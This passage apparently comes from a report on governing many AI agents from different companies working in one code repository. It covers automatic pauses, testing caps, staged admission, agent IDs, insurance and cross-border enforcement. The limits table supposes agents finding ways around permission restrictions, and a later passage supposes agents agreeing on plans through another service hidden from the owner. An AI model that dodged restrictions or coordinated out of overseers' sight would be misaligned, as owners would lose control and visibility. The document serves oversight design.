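An automatic pause also needs measurements. Suppose agents propose 200 changes an hour and the owner normally accepts 60%. If decisions are independent, chance alone moves the share accepted by about 3.5 percentage points in a typical hour. A rule that pauses work when the share falls by 10 points would cause a false alarm about once every three weeks. If agents make the same mistakes at the same time, false alarms will be more frequent.

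| Limit | What the owner has to know first | What should prompt a change |
|---|---|---|
| Agents cannot approve changes or alter accounts | Which permissions each action requires | An agent finds a way around the restriction |
| At most 6,000 tests in 12 hours, shared equally between companies | Testing capacity and who owns each agent | Capacity changes, or some companies leave places unused while others wait |
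| A cap on open changes | How often changes conflict | More conflicts than the estimate predicts |
| A pause when fewer changes succeed | The normal success rate and how much it varies | Repeated false alarms, or a failure that did not trigger the pause |
| Restrictions on messages between agents | How similar groups work with and without messages | More duplicated work, or errors that still spread |

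People with any of the three views could accept the first two limits, but they would disagree about whether to admit all 1,000 agents at once. Someone who wants to study first could run the agents in a sealed copy of the repository, although the companies might later replace the models used in the test. Someone who wants to restrict first might admit 50 agents and double the number only after each successful stage.

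The better choice depends mainly on what happens to the code afterwards. If people check every change and releases are infrequent, opening to everyone is likely to result in wasted work at worst, and the owner would learn quickly from it. But if hospitals automatically install each new version, a single harmful change could cause irreversible damage, which is a strong reason to start with a sealed test or a small group.

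### Who could enforce limits across companies?

The repository's owner can enforce these limits because agents need the owner's permission to change the code. Other platforms have similar power over their users. Chan and colleagues expect platforms to be important in spreading agent IDs, because customers may prefer services where someone is responsible for each agent, and because platforms want to prevent people from using multiple accounts for fraud.

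No single platform can monitor everything an agent does. If agents from several companies meet in the repository but agree on a plan through another service, the repository's owner may see only the resulting changes. A shared system of IDs would help connect those changes to the plan, but both services would have to use it. Agents that people run on their own computers are even harder to monitor, and Chan and colleagues suggest that other agents could report incidents involving them. This reporting would need protection against false reports.

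*Distributional AGI Safety* suggests that governments could set safety goals while licensed private companies compete to check compliance. Insurers could also refuse to cover agents without adequate controls, which would keep those agents out of any market that requires insurance. Insurers would then have an incentive to study how agents fail, but they could price the risk accurately only if companies reported incidents. Because agents operate across borders, Tomašev and colleagues also call for international coordination so that unsafe agents cannot move to a country with weaker rules.

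Shared technical standards, such as Google's Agent2Agent protocol, already let agents from different organisations exchange messages and tasks. These standards make agents easier to connect, but do not by themselves limit what the agents do together. Official advice on interacting agents includes the 2026 study for the Australian government and the principle of multi-agent stability in the companion report to the Singapore Consensus. Such advice can help an operator choose limits, but it does not give anyone the authority to shut out another company's agents.
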